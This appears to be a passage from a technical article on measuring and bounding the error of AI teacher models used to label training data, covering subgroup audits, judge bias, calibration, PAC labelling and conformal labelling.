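These bounds hold for a single audit of a teacher whose settings are already fixed. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, each on a separate sample of 150 inputs, and every prompt has a true error rate of 2%. There is a 63% chance that at least one prompt shows no errors and so appears to have a rate below 2%. The developer should test the chosen prompt again on a new sample.

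### Errors concentrated in a small group

A teacher with an overall error rate of 3% can be wrong on 30% of inputs in a group that makes up 5% of the data, and on only 1.6% of the rest. A student can learn this kind of systematic error as a rule. A random sample of 300 inputs would contain about nine errors, half of them from the 15 or so inputs in the bad group. Nobody would notice the pattern without sorting the errors by group.

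Sorting inputs into groups helps only if each group gets enough checks. If 15 checks in a group find no errors, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is still 18%. For a group that makes up 5% of the data, random sampling would take about 6,000 checks to include 300 from that group, so drawing 300 inputs directly from it takes far fewer checks. The overall error rate is then the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's true share of the data.

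Testing many groups also raises the chance that at least one error bound is too low. With 20 groups and a separate 95% bound for each, that chance can reach 64%. Keeping it below 5% takes about 600 error-free checks per group instead of 300, for the same 1% bound. These tests only cover groups that someone thought to define. Reading the errors from a first sample can suggest other groups, such as long inputs or inputs from one source, which the developer can then test on new inputs.

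### When the reference labels are wrong

Annotators also make mistakes. Suppose a teacher is wrong on 2% of yes-or-no questions, the reference labels are wrong on 5%, and the two kinds of mistake are independent. The teacher and the labels then disagree on 6.8% of questions, and about 72% of these apparent teacher errors are annotator errors.

The audit can also make a teacher look better than it is. If $d$ is the measured disagreement and $r$ is the error rate of the reference labels, the teacher's true error rate is between $d - r$ and $d + r$, by the same argument that linked a student's error to its teacher's. With $r$ at 5%, a measured disagreement of 6.8% is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%. The true rate is at the upper end if all the annotators' mistakes match the teacher's, which is more likely if they see its answer before giving their own. An expert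 can find the annotators' other mistakes by reviewing the disagreements, but needs to review some of the agreements as well to find the shared ones.

For many tasks, people don't agree on the right answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graduate-level researchers compare pairs of chatbot answers. After one annotator was excluded for poor quality, the remaining two agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs. On the essays in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, a typical rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51.4% of the time, and the best model matched the reference label 51.0% of the time. Calling the model's 49% disagreement an error rate would be misleading, since the human raters disagreed about as often. However, matching the human raters' level of agreement doesn't show that the model's scores are good enough to train on.

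### When a model may replace an annotator

When there is no certain answer, researchers can check whether a model is at least as good as another human annotator. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes leaving out each annotator in turn and testing whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as the omitted one did. The model passes if it does so for at least half of the annotators. The test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects.

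*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one of the three with the model's label. It then compares agreement before and after the swap, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. By default, the test allows the swap to increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If the human labels have an agreement of 0.60, for example, agreement after the swap must be at least 0.56. The model passes if agreement meets this minimum in at least about 95% of the resamples.

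With one standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Omar and colleagues counted 95 passes when they used each model's best method, but they chose that method after seeing the results, which raises the count. Models that passed with 300 items could often have passed with about 100. On a set of photographs with known labels, 9 set-ups were at least as accurate as a typical person, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate set-ups passed.

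A model can pass the test and still have a high error rate. If human agreement is close to zero, even random answers can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. They also acknowledge that no test based on human labels can fully account for mistakes that people and the model share. The test replaces only one label in three, whereas in distillation the teacher usually supplies all of them, so its systematic mistakes go straight into the training data.

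### Breaking long answers into checkable parts

A summary or an explanation can be partly right, so an audit has to divide it into claims or steps that a checker can mark separately. The measured error rate depends on which unit is counted. If 2% of a teacher's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about a third of its 20-claim answers contain at least one error. In a mathematical solution, one wrong step can make all the later ones wrong, so it is usually most informative to record the first wrong step.

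To find what a teacher left out of an answer, the checker needs a list of what the answer should contain, because checking the claims it does contain doesn't reveal omissions. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) describes grading summaries of news articles against a checklist, with the full article as the reference. Grading against only part of the article made faithful summaries look unfaithful. The graders never compared a student's summary with the teacher's, because that would have rewarded copying the teacher.

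Claims from the same answer, like samples from the same prompt, tend to be right or wrong together, so 300 claims from 15 answers are worth fewer than 300 independent checks. A standard formula from survey sampling gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, $m$ is the number per answer, and $\rho$ is the correlation between errors in the same answer. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.2, checking the 300 claims estimates the error rate about as precisely as checking 63 independent claims.

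### Estimating error from agreement

Reference labels are expensive, so it is tempting to compare several teachers with one another instead. This can work if their mistakes are independent, meaning that one teacher's mistake on an input gives no information about whether the others are wrong too. Take three teachers answering yes-or-no questions, each with an error rate $e_i$ that is the same for both answers. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

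$$a_{12} = (1-e_1)(1-e_2) + e_1e_2$$

Let $c_{12} = 2a_{12} - 1$. Rearranging gives $c_{12} = (1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$, and the other two pairs work the same way. Multiplying two of these and dividing by the third leaves only the first teacher's error:

$$e_1 = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}}\right)$$

Every term on the right-hand side of the formula comes from counting agreements. The formula also assumes that each teacher is right more than half the time, because three teachers that are always wrong would agree as often as three that are always right.

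The Dawid–Skene model (1979) extends this idea to more than two answers and to teachers that confuse some answers more often than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the usual algorithm, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current estimates of each teacher's errors to calculate the probability of each answer for every input. The second uses those probabilities to update the error estimates.

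When mistakes aren't independent, the estimate is too low. In this table, all three teachers have a true error rate of 20%:

| How the teachers err | Two teachers agree | Estimated error | Error of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 68% | 20% | 10% |
| Together on 10% of inputs, otherwise independently | 82% | 10% | 13% |
| Always together | 100% | 0% | 20% |

The estimate misses the shared mistakes almost entirely, and those are also the ones that a majority vote can't correct.

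*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves a more general version. If models' mistakes can depend on each other in any way, their answers alone are compatible with any share of cases having the true label "yes", from 0% to 100%, because the models might give the same pattern of answers whatever the truth is. Assuming that cases whose true label is "yes" tend to get at least as many "yes" answers as those whose true label is "no" doesn't narrow this range.

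Combining several teachers' labels can give the wrong answer even when each teacher's accuracy is known. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three annotators whose individual error rates are known exactly. Treating them as independent gives the wrong label with near certainty, because the calculation counts redundant votes as separate evidence.

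A small set of reference labels makes other models' verdicts useful again. Suppose a judge model flags a share $q$ of a teacher's outputs as wrong. An audit of the judge shows that it catches at least a share $a$ of real errors and clears at least a share $b$ of correct outputs. Chen and colleagues' bounds then limit the teacher error rate $e$:

$$\frac{q + b - 1}{b} \;\le\; e \;\le\; \frac{q}{a}$$

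If the judge flags 5% of outputs, catches at least 60% of errors and clears at least 97% of correct outputs, the teacher's error rate is between 2.1% and 8.3%. The upper limit is high because the judge may miss up to 40% of the errors. These bounds don't assume that the judge's errors are independent of the teacher's, but the 60% and 97% limits have to hold for this teacher's outputs. A judge audited on a different teacher might be much worse at catching this teacher's errors.

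### How often models share mistakes

Real models are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

| Question set | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
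| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies. Some of this agreement may come from wrong reference labels. When a label is wrong, accurate models will tend to agree on the right answer, and the analysis will count that as a shared mistake. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, so a baseline of random choice among them underestimates how often unrelated models would agree.

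*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones by the formula for effective sample size. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and its best member on 71.8%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time; if their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7%, slightly worse than a simple majority vote.

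Many of those items are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are views that a minority of people hold. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the three most correlated pairs each combined two companies' models.

Building a judge differently doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch compared ordinary language models with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. They took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of seven datasets and checked how often three language models gave the same wrong answer:

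| Decision model | Errors repeated by the language models | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity's Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

The expected figures account for how often each language model gives that wrong answer in general. Disputed labels may explain some of the overlap, because human raters disagreed on most of Jev's confident errors that had several ratings. Shared training may also contribute, because the Decider's training code labels synthetic examples with an OpenAI model from the same series as one of the three language models. Distillation may therefore make models less useful as checks on one another.

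### Judges that favour related models

A judge can also be biased towards models trained on its own outputs. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged the students against one another. For each pair of judges, the bias score measures how far a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other judge gives that student 40%, the average is 50% and the score is 20%.

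| Relation between judge and teacher | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

These scores are for one student model and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed almost no bias. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, so the bias probably doesn't come from recognising them. Style seems to be part of the cause, because rewriting the answers to remove it cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

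A judge model's bias towards its own family is easy to confuse with a difference in answer quality. Awuni and colleagues show that comparing how a judge treats its own family's answers with how it treats other families' answers makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families showed a bias, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Text from a judge's own family was much more predictable to that judge, which accounted statistically for more than half of the bias.

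Other results differ by task. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than other judges did, and removing the explicit grading criteria made little difference. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how well models support people in crisis, found no advantage for models from the same family as one of its three judges.

The simplest precaution is to exclude judges related to the teacher or the student, as the researchers grading news summaries did. But an unrelated judge can still favour answers that resemble its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after accounting for accuracy. Human labels can correct part of the bias. In Li and colleagues' tests, calibrating a judge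 on a separate set of examples reduced one measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3, while changing the judge's instructions didn't help.

### Whether stated confidence predicts errors

A teacher can also report how confident it is in each answer. Its confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score:

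$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated confidence as a fraction, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the sum, while one given with 25% confidence adds 0.06. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. The best two models scored 0.103, but five of the 15 did worse than random guessing. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, so the ranking may not carry over to ordinary labelling.

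Newer models also make confident mistakes. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which covers models from six companies, stated confidence was above 80% for 120 of 167 wrong answers. Confidence can still help identify errors. Suppose a teacher gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and states high confidence in 900, including 36 of the wrong ones. The error rate is 4% among the confident answers and 14% among the others, but discarding the others would remove only 14 of the 50 errors.

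A model's internal probabilities can be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models' stated confidence is near the maximum more than 90% of the time, and that the spread of their token probabilities separates right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a well-calibrated signal of accuracy inside models that is almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Using that signal requires access to the model's internals.

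A teacher's confidence and its agreement with other models fail on the same inputs, so combining them catches fewer errors than two independent checks would. On six of Rao and Callison-Burch's seven datasets, Jev's confidence was somewhat better than chance at distinguishing its right verdicts from its wrong ones, but the language models were most likely to repeat its errors when it was most confident. An audit in which people check only uncertain or disputed answers would miss those errors, so some of the reference labels must cover answers on which the teacher is confident and every other model agrees.

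## Setting a guaranteed limit on labelling error

An audit may show that a teacher is wrong too often for a developer to use all its labels. But most teachers make more mistakes when their confidence is low, so the developer can keep the high-confidence labels and pay experts to label the rest. Choosing the confidence threshold is hard because the developer doesn't know how many of the labels above it are wrong.

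*Minimum Cost Active Labeling* (Qiu, Chintalapudi and Govindan, 2020) describes a method for labelling a whole image collection as cheaply as possible with, for example, at most 5% of the labels wrong. People label some images, a classifier trains on them and labels the images it is most confident about, and people label the rest. After each round, the method fits a curve to the classifier's errors so far to predict how much more training data would help. It stops when another round would cost more than it saves. The total cost was up to six times lower than paying people to label everything, although on one difficult collection the method left almost all the images to people. The method meets the 5% limit only if the fitted curves are right, and it puts no bound on the chance that they are wrong.

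### Probably approximately correct labelling

Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, provide that bound. The developer chooses a limit, such as 5%, and a confidence level, such as 95%. The method then produces a dataset in which, with at least 95% probability, no more than 5% of the labels are wrong. It has five steps:

1. The teacher labels every item and gives each label an uncertainty score.
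2. Experts label a random sample drawn from the whole dataset.
3. For each possible threshold, the developer counts the checked items that the teacher got wrong and whose uncertainty is at or below the threshold. This count gives an upper bound on the share of the dataset that would be wrong if the developer accepted every label up to that threshold.
4. Starting from the lowest threshold, the developer moves up until the bound first exceeds the limit.
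5. The developer accepts the teacher's labels below that point, and experts label everything else.

If the dataset has $N$ items, and $e_i$ is 1 when the teacher's label for item $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, the quantity to bound at threshold $u$ is

$$L(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\,U_i \le u} e_i$$

where $U_i$ is the item's uncertainty score. The sum covers only accepted labels, but the division is by the size of the whole dataset. Items above the threshold count as correct because experts will label them.

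Suppose the limit is 5%, the confidence level is 95% and experts check 500 items. If the teacher got 15 of the 500 wrong with uncertainty under some threshold, the estimate of $L(u)$ is 3%. A normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors:

$$0.03 + 1.645\sqrt{\frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.043$$

The bound is 4.3%, below the 5% limit, so the threshold passes. A higher threshold that accepts 20 mistakes has a bound of 5.4% and fails. The method stops at the 19th mistake, where the bound first exceeds 5%. Checking more items would let the method accept more labels. With 5,000 checked items, accepted mistakes could reach about 4.5% of those items before the method stopped, compared with 3.6% here.

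The uncertainty score can be the teacher's stated confidence, a figure based on its token probabilities, or any other number assigned to each label. The guarantee holds even if the score is useless. But a poor score puts mistakes among the most confident labels, so the method accepts fewer of the teacher's labels and experts have to label more.

The developer can also make some items more likely to be checked than others, as long as each mistake found is weighted by the inverse of its item's chance of being checked. If doubtful items have an 80% chance of being checked and the rest have a 20% chance, a mistake counts 1.25 times in a doubtful item and 5 times in any other.

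### Why one bound is enough

The accepted error can only rise with the threshold, because a higher threshold accepts every label that a lower one did, and some more. Testing hundreds of thresholds therefore doesn't carry the same risk as testing 20 prompts, where one can look good by luck.

Let $u^*$ be the lowest threshold at which the true accepted error exceeds the 5% limit. Every lower threshold is safe, so the method fails only if it moves past $u^*$. It does that only if the bound it computes at $u^*$ is within the limit, and therefore below the true error. A valid 95% bound falls below the true error at most 5% of the time. Wrong bounds at lower thresholds do no harm, and the method reaches higher thresholds only after passing $u^*$. The method therefore fails at most 5% of the time, however many thresholds it tests.

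The normal approximation in the example does not quite meet this standard. If the accepted mistakes made up 5% of the dataset, a sample of 500 would contain 18 or fewer of them about 9% of the time. An exact calculation would put the cutoff at the 17th mistake instead of the 19th. For their main results on text and images, Candès and colleagues use a bound that is valid for any sample size. It rules out an error rate if a gambler betting against that rate at fair odds would have multiplied their stake by 20. When the rate is correct, this happens at most 5% of the time.

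The developer also has to fix the sample size in advance. Someone who checks 500 items, dislikes the result and keeps checking until a higher threshold passes no longer has 95% confidence. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes an audit method, ATLAS, whose error bounds remain valid no matter when the auditor stops.

### How many expert labels it saved

Candès and colleagues tested PAC (probably approximately correct) labelling on three text-labelling tasks with an error limit of 5%, using GPT-4o as the teacher and its stated confidence as the score. They ran each test 1,000 times, and 95% of the runs had an error at or below the figure shown for PAC labelling. The last two columns show results for a simple rule that accepts every label with a stated uncertainty under 10%.

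| Task | GPT-4o's error | PAC labelling: error | Expert labels saved | Simple rule: error | Expert labels saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 37.7% | 4.1% | 14% | 3.0% | 18% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 4.6% | 28% | 10.1% | 63% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 3.8% | 18% | 7.1% | 50% |

PAC labelling stayed within the limit on every task. The simple rule exceeded it on two, and a developer couldn't have known which without checking. The savings were modest, since experts still labelled 72% to 86% of the items. PAC labelling saved more on ImageNet photographs, 60% of the expert labels, where an image classifier had an error rate of 21.7%. When Candès and colleagues switched to the normal approximation, savings on the text tasks rose by 2 to 4 percentage points, but errors rose to between 5.2% and 5.9%.

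The method also works for numerical answers, where it limits the average size of the error instead of the number of mistakes. For protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, one limit was 0.36, about the squared difference between two laboratory measurements of the same protein. AlphaFold's predictions alone had an average error of 3.58. The method kept the average error to about 0.36, and 20% of the structures still did not need to be measured in the laboratory.

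### More than one teacher

Using a second teacher helped much more than adjusting the scores of the first. On the political-bias task, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. When Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between the two for each article, the saving rose to 42%.

The router learns to minimise the number of items that go to experts, rather than simply choosing the model that is more likely to be right. A teacher that was always right but always unsure would save no expert labelling, because its uncertainty would never fall below the threshold. The researchers also trained a new uncertainty score along with the router, so better scores may account for part of the gain. Both training steps need a small set of expert labels.

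GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes and so save more, as long as its confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two uncertainty thresholds to assign questions. A fast model answers the questions with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model answers the middle group, and experts answer the rest. On MATH-500, this cut costs, measured in tokens, by 78.5% compared with using experts for everything, with an average error of 4.0%. However, the slower model got only 4.0% of the problems wrong on its own, so the experts had little to correct. The saving also depends on the assumed cost of an expert answer, which Zeng and colleagues set at 32,768 tokens, the most a model was allowed to write.

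A weak teacher can make labelling more expensive. On a set of logic puzzles, two Llama-based models solved only 13% and 35%. Experts had to answer nearly all of the puzzles, and the total cost was 20% higher than using experts alone.

Zeng and colleagues argue that two thresholds need no correction for multiple tests either. But many pairs of thresholds can have error rates just above the limit, and a search over all pairs could select any that passed by luck. The argument from a single critical threshold doesn't directly rule this out.

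### Limiting errors among the accepted labels

A limit on error across the whole dataset can allow a high error rate among the teacher's own labels. Suppose the teacher labels 2,000 items in a dataset and experts label the other 8,000. A 5% limit allows 500 mistakes, which could be a quarter of the teacher's labels. With the simple rule in the table, 3.0% of the labels in the political bias dataset were wrong, but the teacher had labelled only 18% of the items, so about one in six of its accepted labels was wrong.

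The overall limit is the relevant one if the student trains on the whole dataset. A developer who can't afford experts for the remaining items and trains only on the accepted labels needs a limit on the error among those labels. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) provides one through a method called Conformal Labeling, named after a family of statistical methods that compare a new case with cases whose answers are known.

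Experts first check $n$ of the teacher's labels and find $n_0$ mistakes. Each new label then gets a score, called a p-value, that shows how confident the teacher was compared with those known mistakes:

$$p = \frac{k + v}{n_0 + 1}$$

Here $k$ is the number of known mistakes with lower uncertainty than the new label, and $v$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With 99 known mistakes, a new label whose uncertainty is higher than that of only two of them gets a p-value between 0.02 and 0.03. If the new label is itself a mistake, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has a 3% chance of getting a p-value of 0.03 or less.

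Next, the method estimates how many mistakes it would accept. If there are $m$ new labels and the teacher's error rate is about $(n_0+1)/(n+1)$, accepting every label with a p-value up to $t$ should let in about

$$m \cdot \frac{n_0+1}{n+1} \cdot t$$

mistakes. The method accepts as many labels as it can while this number, divided by the number accepted, stays at or below the target. For example, if the teacher makes mistakes on 10% of 10,000 new labels and 6,000 labels have a p-value of 0.3 or less, accepting those 6,000 should let in about 300 mistakes, or 5%.

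On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, a Qwen3 model had an error rate of 21.4%. With a target error rate of 10%, Conformal Labeling accepted 72% of the model's answers, and 10.0% of those were wrong. The method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but the share of correct answers it accepted depended heavily on the quality of the uncertainty score. On hard mathematics problems with a 2.5% target, it accepted 27% of a model's correct answers when the score was based on token probabilities, and 95% when the score was based on how often the model repeated its answer over several attempts.

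| | PAC labelling | Conformal Labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Limits mistakes as a share of | The whole dataset | The accepted labels |
| Meaning of the guarantee | The share exceeds the limit in at most 5% of runs, at 95% confidence | The share is within the limit on average over many runs |
| Remaining items | Experts label them | The developer can leave them out |

Because Conformal Labeling controls only an average, a single run can exceed the target. In the MMLU test with 1,000 checked labels, 48% of runs did. Most were close to the target, and only one run in ten had an error share above 11.4%. With 10 checked labels, one run in ten was above 21.4%. A developer who will label only one dataset, and only once, may therefore prefer the PAC form of guarantee. Leaving out the remaining items also has a drawback, since they are often the hard questions that a student gains most from.

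### Correcting an estimate instead of the labels

When a developer or researcher needs only a total or an average, such as the share of positive reviews, prediction-powered inference gives a reliable estimate without correcting any labels. The method uses a small set of expert labels to measure the model's error, then adjusts the estimate from the large unlabelled set for that error (*Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, 2025).

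Suppose a teacher model labels 62% of 10,000 reviews positive. On 500 other reviews from the same source, it labels 61% positive, while experts label 57% positive. The teacher's figure is 4 points too high on the checked reviews, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 58%. This correction doesn't change the 10,000 labels or identify which ones are wrong, so a student trained on them in the ordinary way would still learn the teacher's mistakes.

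The same correction can be part of the training loss, however:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{expert}} + \lambda\left(L_{\text{teacher}}^{\text{unchecked}} - L_{\text{teacher}}^{\text{checked}}\right)$$

The first term compares the student with the expert labels. The second compares it with the teacher's labels on unchecked items, and the third does the same on checked items. If both sets of items come from the same source, the second and third terms are equal on average and cancel. For example, the teacher's labels on unchecked reviews might push the student to read sarcasm as praise, but the third term subtracts the same push, measured on the checked reviews. The teacher's labels then affect only the amount of noise in training.

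*Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) adjusts $\lambda$ automatically during training. It proves that the student's training converges faster when the teacher is more accurate, and that an inaccurate teacher doesn't bias it. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar correction to image generators that learn from preference judgements.

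The drawback is that the cancellation is only as precise as the expert sample. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that the noise has a minimum set by the number of expert labels, and adding more teacher labels can't reduce it further. They therefore correct only part of the teacher's bias in exchange for less noise. When teacher labels are plentiful, the best fraction to correct is

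$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the teacher's bias in the gradient, $n$ is the number of expert labels in each training step, and $S$ is the noise per expert label that the teacher's labels can't remove. If $B^2$ is 0.01 and $S$ is 1, the best choice with 100 expert labels is to correct half the bias. With 900, it is to correct 90%.

Frankel and colleagues tested this on language models of up to 3 billion parameters, using preference training and reinforcement learning, and it did better than earlier correction methods. They also proved a theorem on how close training comes to a point where further steps no longer improve the true loss on average, but it doesn't limit how often the finished student is wrong.

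### Where the mistakes fall

None of the overall limits controls how the remaining mistakes are distributed. Under a 5% limit, a teacher could mislabel every item in a group that makes up 4% of the dataset. This is most likely when the teacher is confidently wrong about that group, because the method then accepts those labels first.

*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a model that decided which intensive-care alarms to silence, with a guaranteed 5% limit on unsafe decisions. The overall rate stayed within the limit, but the rate for the small group of alarms without a usable pulse signal was 7.5%, compared with 2.9% for alarms with complete signals. The counts are small (16 unsafe decisions out of 213 in the group without a usable pulse signal) and include some alarms more than once.

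Huang and colleagues saw the same problem on MMLU, where the overall error share met the target but the share for machine-learning questions didn't. Running their method separately for each subject fixed this, but each subject then needed its own set of checked labels.

Knowing which group each item belongs to can also save money. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a teacher is always confident and wrong on one group, and always unsure and right on another. PAC labelling would send the whole second group to experts, even though the teacher's labels for it were already correct. In a political-bias labelling task, they corrected GPT-4o's confidence separately for five groups of news sources, which raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%. The limit still applied only to the total error across all groups.

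### Inputs that change

PAC labelling covers one fixed dataset, and the other methods assume that the checked items come from the same source as the rest. If the developer later adds inputs of a different kind, none of their guarantees covers the new inputs. Huang and colleagues tested this by choosing thresholds on ordinary photographs and applying them to artificially brightened ones. With a 10% target, the error share rose to about 11.7%. In a similar test, Zeng and colleagues' method stayed within its limit, though this wasn't guaranteed.

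Zhang, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review*, maintain the guarantee by having experts check labels throughout the process. They label cells in microscope images of tissue, where the mixture of cell types changes as a pathologist moves across a slide. For each cell, their method lists every type that is plausible given the model's output. It accepts the model's label if the list contains no more than one type, and otherwise gives the list to the pathologist. Experts also check a random 10% of each batch, regardless of the model's confidence. If the lists miss the true type too often, the method makes later lists longer, so it accepts fewer labels.

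With a 10% limit, up to 70% of cells skipped expert review and the cumulative error stayed below the limit. The guarantee makes no assumption about how the inputs change, but it applies to the long-run average, so a single batch can exceed the limit, and the method only reacts afterwards. A second version gives the same long-run guarantee within each true cell type, which matters for rare types.

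In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores text that the student writes, and that text changes with every update. A limit on teacher error for a stored set of questions therefore doesn't carry over to the teacher's scores for text the student writes later.

### What counts as a mistake

Every guarantee depends on how a mistake is defined, and most of these methods treat the expert as always right. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* acknowledges that experts can be wrong. In PAC labelling, experts often supply most of the labels. If they label 86% of the dataset, as in the political-bias task, and get 5% of those labels wrong, their mistakes alone mislabel 4.3% of the dataset.

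Error is harder to define for generated text. On mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues' limit applies to whole solutions that an automatic check can mark right or wrong. If the check covers only the final answer, it accepts solutions that reach the correct answer through a lucky guess or faulty reasoning, so a 5% limit on wrong answers does not limit errors in the steps.

Zeng and colleagues tried a measure that covers the whole text. An embedding model turns the teacher's solution and a reference solution into lists of numbers, and the loss is one minus the cosine similarity between them. Their method kept this loss within the chosen limit on MATH-500. But this only limits how much the two texts differ, and a small difference can matter a great deal. The loss could be close to zero for a solution with one wrong sign and large for a correct solution that takes another route.

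These limits do not prevent hidden traits from transferring, because a dataset of number lists could have an error rate of zero and still pass on the teacher's preference for owls.

### From the labels to the student

A limit on label errors limits the student's errors only indirectly, because the student's error rate can exceed the labels' error rate by up to the share of labels it disagrees with. For new inputs, the developer would need to know how often the student disagrees with labels that don't exist yet. Testing the student against expert labels on a fresh random sample bounds its error rate directly.

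Huang and colleagues tested whether accepted labels help a student, using artificial data with ten classes. They trained a classifier on 2,000 correctly labelled examples, had it label 18,000 more, and retrained it with the labels that Conformal Labeling accepted at a 10% target. Across three kinds of classifier, accuracy rose from 64.9% to 69.6%, from 65.7% to 68.3%, and from 59.8% to 60.1%.

The experiment can't show that the error limit caused those gains, because it didn't include a student trained on all 18,000 labels. The method also used 2,000 additional correct labels to choose which of the 18,000 to accept, and the researchers didn't test whether adding those 2,000 to the training data instead would have helped more.
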